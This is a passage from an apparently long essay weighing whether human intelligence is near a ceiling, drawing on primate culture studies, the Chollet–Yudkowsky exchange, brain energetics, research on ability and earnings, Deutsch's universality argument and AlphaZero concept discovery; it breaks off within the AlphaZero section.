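The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her over 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the trick, all after watching at least nine successes. This counts against the view that apes learn only what they could have invented by themselves. But most of the chimpanzees never learned it, including a female called Renate who watched 406 times.

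So chimpanzees have the beginnings of what culture requires. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all. But she says Dean and colleagues' data don't show that chimpanzees lack it completely. Even a difference of degree in how well animals copy could matter enormously if the group loses a skill with each copying error.

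### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet relied heavily on culture in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The title refers to the runaway self-improvement that Good imagined. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded.)

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we don't face all possible problems. Our world is full of regularities, whereas in most possible worlds the past is no guide to the future. Someone who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance will predict a coin with that bias well and most others badly. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads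 a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so its predictions soon become accurate for any biased coin. A person also notices when heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect.

This is a good answer to Chollet, since it shows how one method can be more general than another in a world like ours. But it doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data, at the top of his ranking, but no real machine could run it.

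Chollet's argument from culture is stronger. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote, and he too pointed to feral children, who grew up without human company. He held that our intelligence lies mostly in our civilisation, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much as a clever person does now. Otherwise, he argued, people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional power.

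Yudkowsky compared a child's need for company with the brain's need for something to see. The visual part of the brain needs light to develop, but light does not contain the design for it. Light was always present, so the brain could evolve to depend on it, and it could evolve to depend on company in the same way. We therefore can't infer from a child's need for other people how much of her intelligence came from them. This greatly weakens the argument from feral children, though it doesn't show that culture contributed little.

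Yudkowsky argued from genetics that even Einstein had the same basic mental equipment as his neighbours. If a new mental ability needs ten genes to work together, and each is present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, so evolution can hardly favour the combination. Complicated abilities therefore spread only when nearly everyone has their parts. If he is right, we can't use the range of human talent to work out where the limit for all minds lies. We may still learn something from it about small improvements, and here Chollet has a point. If the ablest people have only modest power over events, people with slightly better brains of the same kind might not have much more.

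Yudkowsky's favourite reply was to ask why Chollet's arguments don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. When Chollet described the belief that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment, Yudkowsky called it "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". This reply works against several arguments, such as the argument that every mind depends on its surroundings, since that is equally true of chimpanzees. But it doesn't work against the argument from culture, because that argument explains why humans got ahead of chimpanzees. One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports the argument from culture. People in 1517 had the same brains as we do, but he wrote that someone from that time would not recognise the plan of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a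 gas depends on its pressure.

### Brains, culture or both

If individual intelligence explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, the standard argument holds up well. Yudkowsky supports this reading with the growth of the brain over the past few million years. Brains use a lot of energy, and evolution should stop enlarging them once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighs the energy it uses. Since they kept growing, he infers that each addition brought larger returns than the one before. But these returns are in surviving children, and a larger brain may have led to more of them because the group had more knowledge worth learning.

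The rival explanation is culture. Its best-known defender is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues for it in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich describes explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. All 129 men of John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died, many on or near King William Island, where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they had not learned how to hunt seals through the ice.

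History supports the same conclusion. People have had brains of about the present size for some 300,000 years, and for about 96 per cent of that time they all lived by hunting and gathering. Nearly all of the growth in human power came afterwards, without any large change in the brain.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes further and calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none". On this view, humans were simply the first species to become constant imitators. Attempts to teach chimpanzees human culture are evidence against this. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee called Nim brought up among people who used sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs but never produced anything much like a sentence. A child in the same home would have learned the language. Even if the child's only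 advantage is a talent for imitation, that is still a difference between a child's brain and a chimpanzee's.

So it is more plausible that a small cognitive gain made culture possible and culture did the rest. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a group has *K* skills. Each generation keeps a share *p* of them, invents *a* new ones from scratch, and invents a further *bK* by building on what it knows. The next generation then has

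*K*′ = (*p* + *b*)*K* + *a*.

If *p* + *b* is less than 1, the stock of skills levels off at *a*/(1 − *p* − *b*). If the sum is more than 1, the stock keeps growing. Suppose *p* is 0.95, *a* is 10, and the group starts with no skills. With *b* at 0.04, the group never gets beyond 1,000 skills. With *b* at 0.06, it has about 144,000 after 500 generations, which is roughly the time since farming began. Members of the two groups would be hard to tell apart on a test, even though only the second group would have villages.

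These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the calculation shows that the huge gap between humans and chimpanzees may greatly exaggerate the difference between individual minds. It also shows why more intelligence can still help after a group passes the threshold. If *b* rises again, from 0.06 to 0.07, the group has about ten million skills after the same 500 generations, about seventy times as many as at 0.06. Copying can't improve beyond *p* = 1, when nothing is lost, but invention has no obvious limit. In reality, growth would slow once a group ran out of useful things to discover.

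The three readings lead to different expectations about a mind well above ours:

| What separated us from chimpanzees | What a much better mind would gain | What would count against this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Another gap like the one between chimpanzees and us | Much abler minds achieving little more with the same knowledge |
| Culture | Little from thinking alone, more from new observations | A system going far beyond inherited knowledge with few new observations |
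| A small cognitive gain that made culture possible | Faster accumulation, and a sudden jump if there is another threshold | Better learners and inventors accumulating knowledge no faster |

Yudkowsky thought the game of go already provided a case against crediting culture. People took centuries to learn to play it well, and no one could have rediscovered all that knowledge alone. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and overtook human players after three days of games against itself. *Limits to Learning* answers that go is special because a program can generate as many practice games as it needs, but can't generate observations of the real world by playing against itself. This limit applies to medicine, where somebody has to try the drug, but much less to mathematics, where a computer can check many proofs without observing the world.

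Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. The game shows that people combine their intelligence poorly and that one able person can beat a crowd. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games, so he was hardly an example of intelligence without culture.

### What machines inherit

Companies train language models on a large share of everything people have written, so an AI system doesn't have to start without culture, as a feral child does. *Limits to Learning* itself compares this training to the way children absorb a culture by imitation. If humans have already crossed the threshold, AI systems trained this way start out past it.

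They inherit more than any one person could, though not everything. Much practical skill never gets written down, and reading how to tie a knot teaches less than practising with a rope. They also pass on what they have learned better than people do. Yudkowsky observes in his MIRI reply that every newborn human has to start learning from the beginning, while a computer can copy what another computer has learned. That amounts to a *p* of very nearly 1 in the calculation above.

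Those who credit culture can still argue that machines will slow down once they have absorbed what humans know. *Limits to Learning* argues that an individual can hardly become much more intelligent than the culture around it, because going further takes trial and error in the real world. The essay compares having an IQ of 200 with having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many people would choose the papers, perhaps rightly. But someone has to write those papers, and the choice doesn't tell us how much sooner smarter researchers would finish them.

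The cultural reading is therefore much less reassuring than it first appears. It casts doubt only on the idea that a single brilliant machine, cut off from new data, could far surpass humanity. Machines could still build on human culture faster than humans do if they learn from it more accurately and invent more.

### A trend from two points

Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives us only two points, and any number of curves pass through two points. The standard argument relies on extending a straight line through them. The returns to intelligence might keep rising beyond humans, or they might rise only between chimpanzees and humans and be flat on either side. We don't even know how far apart to draw the points, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence.

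Our extinct relatives supply a few more data points, but they don't form a neat line either. *Homo erectus* had a brain about two thirds the size of ours, and stone hand axes changed little over more than a million years. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but never became numerous. Then our species, with no larger a brain, took over the planet. That looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise, which supports the idea of a threshold but is little evidence of what greater intelligence could achieve beyond it.

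In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we were the first to do it. Only about 12,000 years separate the first farms from the Moon landings, too little time for evolution to develop our brains far past the minimum. A critic could answer that people lived as hunters for nearly 300,000 years before that, so they may have passed the minimum long before they farmed and lacked only a stable climate or enough neighbours. Even so, being the first species to pass the minimum gives us no reason to think we are near the ceiling.

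Just before humans appeared, an ape able to reason about intelligence might well have decided, wrongly, that the important steps were all behind it. It could have noted that, unlike an ant, it recognised its friends, made plans and used tools. Someone who believes in a ceiling may make a similar argument today, that culture was the last big step and nothing comparable remains.

The ape would have been wrong, so we should not trust this kind of reasoning merely because it sounds convincing to us. But the ape's story would give a creature that really was at the top no reason to change its mind. The comparison with ants removes one argument for a ceiling without showing that there isn't one. It is also a little unfair to people who now believe humans are near the ceiling, since they can name a definite step, cumulative culture, and explain why it might happen only once.

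The ape could have made a second mistake by looking at power instead of ability. Ecologists estimate that ants now outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. An ape that measured the benefits of intelligence by comparing its own numbers with the ants' would have concluded that intelligence was hardly worth having. Its observations would have been accurate, but it could not have learned from them what a slightly different ape could do.

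## Whether the human brain is at a limit

We have some evidence about how much better a brain could get. We know roughly what kept human brains from growing larger and how much computing physics allows for the energy they use. We can also check whether greater ability still benefits people who are already among the most able.

### Where natural selection stops

If intelligence helped our ancestors as much as people suppose, those with slightly better brains should have had more children, and brains should have improved until further improvement brought no net benefit. Human brains stopped getting larger about 300,000 years ago. Someone who thinks human intelligence is near the ceiling could take this as a sign that brains had reached that point.

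But selection depends on the drawbacks of intelligence as well as its benefits. It favours a further increase in intelligence as long as the increase gains its owner more surviving children than are lost to the demands of the brain it requires, and it stops when the gain and loss are equal. At a ceiling, a further increase would gain almost no surviving children. So if the losses were rising steeply with intelligence, selection would have stopped while more intelligence was still very useful.

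An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that this share is about two thirds in a five-year-old. Foragers had to find enough food to supply this energy even in bad years.

A baby's head also barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and a newborn's brain has less than a third of its adult volume. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply, more than her pelvis, determines when birth happens, because by late pregnancy her body is using energy almost as fast as it can. Either way, a larger brain at birth would have put mothers and babies at greater risk.

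Large brains are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, 2.5 million times slower than light, and the thinnest carry them at only about one metre per second. In a fibre with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so doubling the speed requires doubling the width, which quadruples the space the fibre fills. The brain must then grow to fit the thicker fibres, so signals have further to travel.

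Natural selection also reflects only part of the benefit of intelligence. When a clever forager invented a better trap, the neighbours could copy it without feeding a larger brain. Selection acts mainly through the inventor's own children, who got only a small part of the gain. It also favoured the talents that helped people hunt and gather, so a gift for algebra brought very little advantage before algebra existed.

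Most of these limits don't apply to machines. Their owners can buy more electricity, and a computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal. Chips and cooling cost money, so companies will also stop adding computing power at some point, but there's no reason to expect them to stop where evolution did.

Bostrom's suggestion that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation fits this account. Our intelligence would then simply be the level reached by a brain that needs a lot of energy and that hunters could just about feed, and such a brain need not be the best possible.

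### Energy, speed and computing

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat a computer must give off to erase one bit, the smallest unit of information. This minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would be enough to erase about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits every second at that minimum.

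To tell how close the brain comes to this limit, we need to know how much computing it does, which nobody can measure directly. Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. One way starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. Each synapse handles 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetical operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain. After weighing the other methods, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

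| Operations per second needed to match a brain | Bits that 20 watts could erase for each operation |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 67,000 |
| 10²¹ | 6.7 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, physics would allow the brain's computing to be done with about 7,000 times less energy if each operation erases a thousand bits. The factor would be in the millions if each operation erased only one bit, but real circuits erase many. On the highest estimate, with a thousand bits erased per operation, there would be no gap. These estimates also concern how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, and the cells themselves may do far more physical work than that. So the brain could probably be much more energy-efficient, but how much more is very uncertain.

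Present-day chips are less energy-efficient than the brain. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, but it draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. This matters less than it seems, because a machine isn't limited to 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares the speed of transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with that of nerve cells, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times per second. If a machine needed a thousand transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of a single nerve impulse, then at a billion steps per second it could still do the work of a million impulses per second, 10,000 times the nerve cell's rate. The page describes this as a lower bound on what physics allows, but the estimate leaves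 out the work of determining whether a cell should fire, and nobody knows how many steps that takes.

But better hardware doesn't guarantee better results. A delivery company looking for the shortest round trip through 20 towns might have a computer that can just manage to check every route overnight. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 24 towns with the same method, because each extra town multiplies the number of routes. A better method gains far more. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, which nobody could do by checking each route. A machine with vastly more computing power than a brain might therefore achieve only slightly more if it thought in the wrong way, or if the task left little room for improvement. Still, judging by the physical numbers, the brain's speed and power supply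 are nowhere near the limits for a thinking machine.

### Do the ablest people still gain?

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. He gave children of about 12 the mathematics test that American students take to get into college. This test distinguishes between pupils who all get full marks on ordinary school tests. The study has followed more than 5,000 people into adulthood.

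Ability seems to keep mattering even among very high scorers. Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2005 on 1,975 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent as children. Those with higher scores within this group later earned more doctorates and patents. Roughly a quarter of the group earned doctorates. Harrison Kell and colleagues (2013) followed 320 people who had been in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, and 44 per cent of them had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults. The scores may not explain the whole difference, because families chose to enter their children for these tests and the highest scorers may have had more encouragement afterwards.

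Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, avoided the problem of self-selected volunteers by using four representative groups, 48,558 people in all, from the United States and Britain. They found that higher ability in youth did not stop helping, or start to hurt, beyond an IQ of about 100 or 120. For most outcomes in work, education, health and social life, the relationship with ability was either close to a straight line or very weak. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome, and allowing the line to bend explained only another 0.1 per cent on average.

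A relationship that is linear for most people may still change at the extremes. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that the links between childhood ability and adult wealth were roughly linear for most people but not at the ends of the range. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a sample the size of Brown and colleagues' contains about 1,100 people above an IQ of 130, about 65 above 145, and one or two above 160. Such a sample is large enough to test for a threshold at 120 but includes far too few people at the top to study people like Einstein.

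The best-known contrary result comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which used the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying they found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are more deserving than those who earn half as much.

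But this study measured the average ability of people at each level of pay, not the effect of ability on pay. Suppose that extra ability always raises a person's wages, but luck and family connections also make a few people rich. The highest-paid group would then include many lucky people of good but not outstanding ability. Average ability would level off at the highest levels of pay, even though everyone there would have earned more with more ability.

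The plateau doesn't appear in neighbouring Finland either. In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis on similar military tests there, with 336,000 men in the strictest sample. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had average test scores around the 60th percentile. The average was around the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for those in the top percentile, so scores rose increasingly steeply with earnings. Terviö also calculated average earnings at each level of ability and found that they rose throughout, slightly faster near the top.

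Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then compared Finland with Norway, using more than 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024) quotes their abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above men with middling earnings, who scored half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. In both countries the link between ability and earnings was steepest at the top.

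Terviö called Sweden's different result a mystery. The definition of earnings may explain some of the difference, since the Finnish figures include business income while the Swedish ones cover wages. One country's wages are weak evidence that ability stops helping, especially against the larger Finnish and Norwegian samples.

Wages are also an odd measure of what intelligence can achieve. People compete for well-paid jobs, so someone slightly cleverer than their rivals can earn twice as much without adding much to what the world can do. Wages can also understate what intelligence achieves. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to their customers. Inventions are a better measure. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which about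 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

All these results concern the slope of *R*(*x*) up to the best human, *h*. They make it very unlikely that more intelligence stops helping somewhere inside the human range. They also count against a ceiling just above us if returns fade gradually before they reach zero, as they do for most abilities, because with a ceiling that close we should already see returns clearly fading. They can't rule out an abrupt ceiling, and they provide almost no evidence about a mind as far above Einstein as he was above a chimpanzee.

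### From an ordinary person to Einstein

How much the human slope tells us about minds beyond the human range depends partly on how wide that range is. Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), on the site Read the Sequences, that it is tiny. He drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and a long empty stretch to their right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, he wrote, so they are close together among all possible brains. He also argued that human brains struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper because evolution shaped them for hunting and for arguing over the meat.

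The multiplication example shows a lot of room for improvement in one skill, but Yudkowsky's scale only assumes that there is room above humans for intelligence in general. He filled that space with giant minds from science fiction, and he admitted that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. Similar brain parts also don't guarantee similar abilities, since a small change to a brain might greatly change what it can do.

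AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied that the range of human intelligence is large compared with the range below it. People's results on the same task can differ greatly. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. AI Impacts acknowledges that skills other than general intelligence may explain some of these differences, and it leaves open how far intelligence can extend above the human level.

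Katja Grace, who founded the project, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that similar human brains needn't mean machines will cross the range of human intelligence quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of them slow because of a broken fuel tank. An afternoon's repairs might make a slow one fast, because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a first car from scratch may reach the same low speed and still need two centuries of work to build a fast one. Grace suggests that less able people may similarly have the same brain design as geniuses but more harmful mutations.

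If harmful mutations explain much of the variation in intelligence, that is evidence against a ceiling at the human level. New mutations arise in every generation, so even Einstein probably had some that lowered his intelligence. A person with none of them might be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, without any improvement in the brain's basic design.

AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks. The table gives the totals from AI Impacts (2020) and, for an eye disease caused by diabetes, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

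| Task | Part of the range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 50 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Detecting eye disease | just below expert to expert | about 10 years |
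| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The games fit the view that the human range is wide. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs reached beginner level within 19 years of the first attempt, then took over 30 more to surpass all human players. The evidence from classifying photographs points the other way. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. These periods also depend on how much money and computing power people put in, so they are a poor measure of the distance between minds. Counting from the first program written for a game also leaves out the earlier work that made such programs possible.

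In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. He added that the time was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that he had not changed his mind about the vast space above Einstein. The longer time affects how much warning people might get before machines surpass them, but we can infer little from it about a ceiling, because a machine that takes thirty years to reach the top of the human range may still continue past it, as the go programs did.

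### What experts do when they think

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) examines how human experts get good results. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will best achieve one's goals. Sotala draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied people such as firefighters making decisions under pressure. Novices try to reason through their options, while experts usually recognise the kind of situation they are in and so know what to watch for, what should happen next and what to do.

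One of Klein's cases was a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, yet oddly quiet. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The scene didn't match the pattern he had learned from other fires.

When experts don't recognise a situation, they run a mental simulation. A firefighter might picture a harness on different parts of a trapped person's body and judge whether each position would cause an injury. A good simulation also depends on experience, because the expert has to know what to include.

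Sotala concludes that machines could substantially improve on humans at both recognition and simulation. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 250 days a year, will have seen half a million after forty years, while a machine can learn from many millions. Klein found that people's mental simulations rarely contain more than about three moving parts and six steps. Computers routinely simulate bridges and aircraft with millions of parts, although somebody has to know the rules that govern them.

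Practice can also take people much further than most of us expect. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes Trevor Rainbolt, who can name the country where a photograph was taken after seeing it for a tenth of a second. The post offers him as a hint of what a superintelligence might do. Commenters answered that his skill comes largely from deliberate practice and that his videos show his best guesses, so he is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence. He is better evidence that ordinary human performance can be far below what a task allows because few people have practiced it much.

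Sotala grants that even a superhuman mind might have only a modest advantage in predicting a society, because looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and small errors grow. But he points out that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't mean humans are close to it.

Skill also needs feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges are among the professionals who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers are among those who perform badly. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but a parole board never learns how a prisoner it kept inside would have behaved if released. Greater intelligence couldn't supply the missing result, but it might help someone design a fair experiment that would.

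## Whether any kind of understanding lies above ours

Humans may be slow and forgetful but still able to understand everything that any mind can. If so, a machine could be much faster than us and have a far better memory, but it could never have ideas beyond our understanding, as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee's. Humans would already have reached the limit of what minds can understand. François Chollet argues for a different limit, on how efficiently a mind can learn, and thinks humans are close to it.

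### Humans as universal learners

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case for the first claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people universal explainers, by which he means that each of us could create an explanation of anything that has one, and so come to understand anything understandable, given enough time and memory.

Deutsch compares this ability to a system of numerals. Roman numerals need new letters as numbers grow, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number, so no later system could let people write more of them. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold when they became able to explain things. Another mind might be faster or hold more in memory at once, but people can make up the difference with paper and computers.

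The comparison also shows how the argument could go wrong. A numeral system that can represent every whole number can't represent one half without a new kind of notation. People who had never thought of fractions would not notice the gap and might reasonably have called their numerals complete.

Deutsch replies that if some things were beyond human understanding, the world would not be fully explicable, and he regards believing that as believing in the supernatural. But something can have an explanation that a particular mind can't grasp. Chimpanzees can't understand eclipses, yet eclipses aren't supernatural. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, and that the only fundamental divide is between minds that can create them and minds that can't. He still has to show that there is no other divide, and for that he relies on a famous result about computers.

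### What Turing proved

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains the other machine's rules. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow such rules too. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle work through it by hand and reach the same answers.

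The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, connects this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The institute estimates in a post that someone running an AI program this way would be about a quadrillion times too slow. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a computer would need to do 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a brain. A person doing one operation per second would take 32 million years to do what that computer does in one second. If the program included one number for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, writing those numbers out at a thousand per sheet would produce a stack of paper about 10,000 kilometres high.

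A defender of universality can accept all this, since the claim was only about what people could do with enough time and memory. But Searle's example raises a harder problem, because the person in the room produces good answers without understanding them. Turing's result guarantees that a patient person can get the right output, but it doesn't settle whether that person could ever understand why the output is right.

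Universality in Turing's sense is also very common. The chip in a washing machine would have it if someone attached enough memory, but it would still need the right program to understand quantum mechanics. If humans are universal learners, it must be because of how they learn, and Turing proved nothing about that.

The phrase "given enough time" also leaves out most of what we normally mean by intelligence. With unlimited time, a computer could prove everything the greatest mathematician could by mindlessly listing every possible string of symbols and checking whether each one is a proof. But with an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ strings of only 60 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mathematician does far better within a human lifetime because she tries good ideas early.

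### Which people are universal?

Which humans does the claim cover? Suppose nobody had discovered quantum mechanics, and we gave a person with an IQ of 70 eternal youth, a laptop and every book written so far. Would that person eventually discover it? If not, would someone with an IQ of 80, or 90? A defender who names a threshold has to explain why a person ten points below it could never reach some ideas, when an extra ten points above it would only make a person faster. A defender who says that universality comes in degrees concedes that another mind could have more of it than we do.

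Deutsch himself thinks that everyone qualifies, and that people differ mainly in what they know and care about. Nobody can run the experiment. But a sharp line isn't absurd, because a small difference in degree can have an unlimited effect. In the calculation about cumulative culture, a group with *p* + *b* just below 1 never got past a thousand skills, while a group just above 1 kept gaining them. There could be a similar threshold for individuals. Someone who forgets as fast as she learns will stop making progress, however long she lives, while someone who forgets a little more slowly may continue indefinitely.

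Even so, people on the same side of that line could progress at very different speeds. If one person needs five years to understand a theory and another would need five hundred, the second will die without understanding it. The difference is merely quantitative, but it still puts anyone competing with a faster mind at a disadvantage.

### Ideas too large to hold in mind

Most people can keep only a few separate things in mind at once, usually estimated at about seven, although some psychologists put the number nearer four. Defenders of universality say that writing things down removes this limit. Towell disagrees in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, because a notebook stores things without letting anyone think about them all together. A person can write down 500 variables but still compare only about seven at a time, so Towell argues that people will miss patterns that exist only across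 all 500.

This is too strong. A lamp could be wired to light whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on. If people set the switches at random, watching any seven of them, or even 499, doesn't help predict whether the lamp will light. Yet anyone who suspects the rule can check it by walking along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even, so a pattern involving 500 things can take very little memory to follow. The difficult part is thinking of the rule.

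Other patterns may have no such shortcut. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the folded shape of a protein, which depends on how hundreds or thousands of its parts affect one another. Scientists can check a prediction in the laboratory, but they can't follow in detail how the program arrived at it. Similarly, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, they used a computer to check more than a thousand cases. A person can understand any one case, and why checking them all settles the question, but nobody holds the whole proof in mind at once.

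Whether humans "understand" such things depends on how much of the work we let the tool do. If getting a reliable answer from a machine counts as understanding, tools greatly extend our understanding and will extend it further as they improve. But then we learn little about human minds from the claim that humans can understand anything. If understanding means seeing for oneself why the answer is right, the claim is much more informative, but AlphaFold is some evidence against it.

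Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the idea that human intelligence is general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that evolution made us good at what our survival required, and that we feel general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that the brain is general in Turing's sense, since given enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, a brain with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

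That fraction is tiny, but it is a poor measure of what we are missing. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible sets of answers, and a rule can label each set "good" or "bad". Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to write out about a billion labels. A machine could store the list and look up labels in it, but it would understand the rule no better than we do, because the rule has no pattern to understand. Yudkowsky's answer to the "no free lunch" theorem applies here too.

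Their example from chess is better, because chess is full of patterns. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues say he is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that would beat him easily. Carlsen's lifetime of study shows about how far a human brain can adapt to the game, and the programs have gone further. But he might still be able to understand the programs' ideas if someone explained them.

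### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that the program used and people did not, and to teach them to top players.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, so that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, written *v·z*, measures how strongly the concept is present. When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares several possible continuations. The researchers looked for a *v* with as few non-zero weights as possible that satisfied

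*v·z*⁺ ≥ *v·z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ comes from the continuation AlphaZero preferred and *z*⁻ from a worse one. Such a *v* describes something the program was trying to bring about. They reversed the sign to find things it was trying to avoid.

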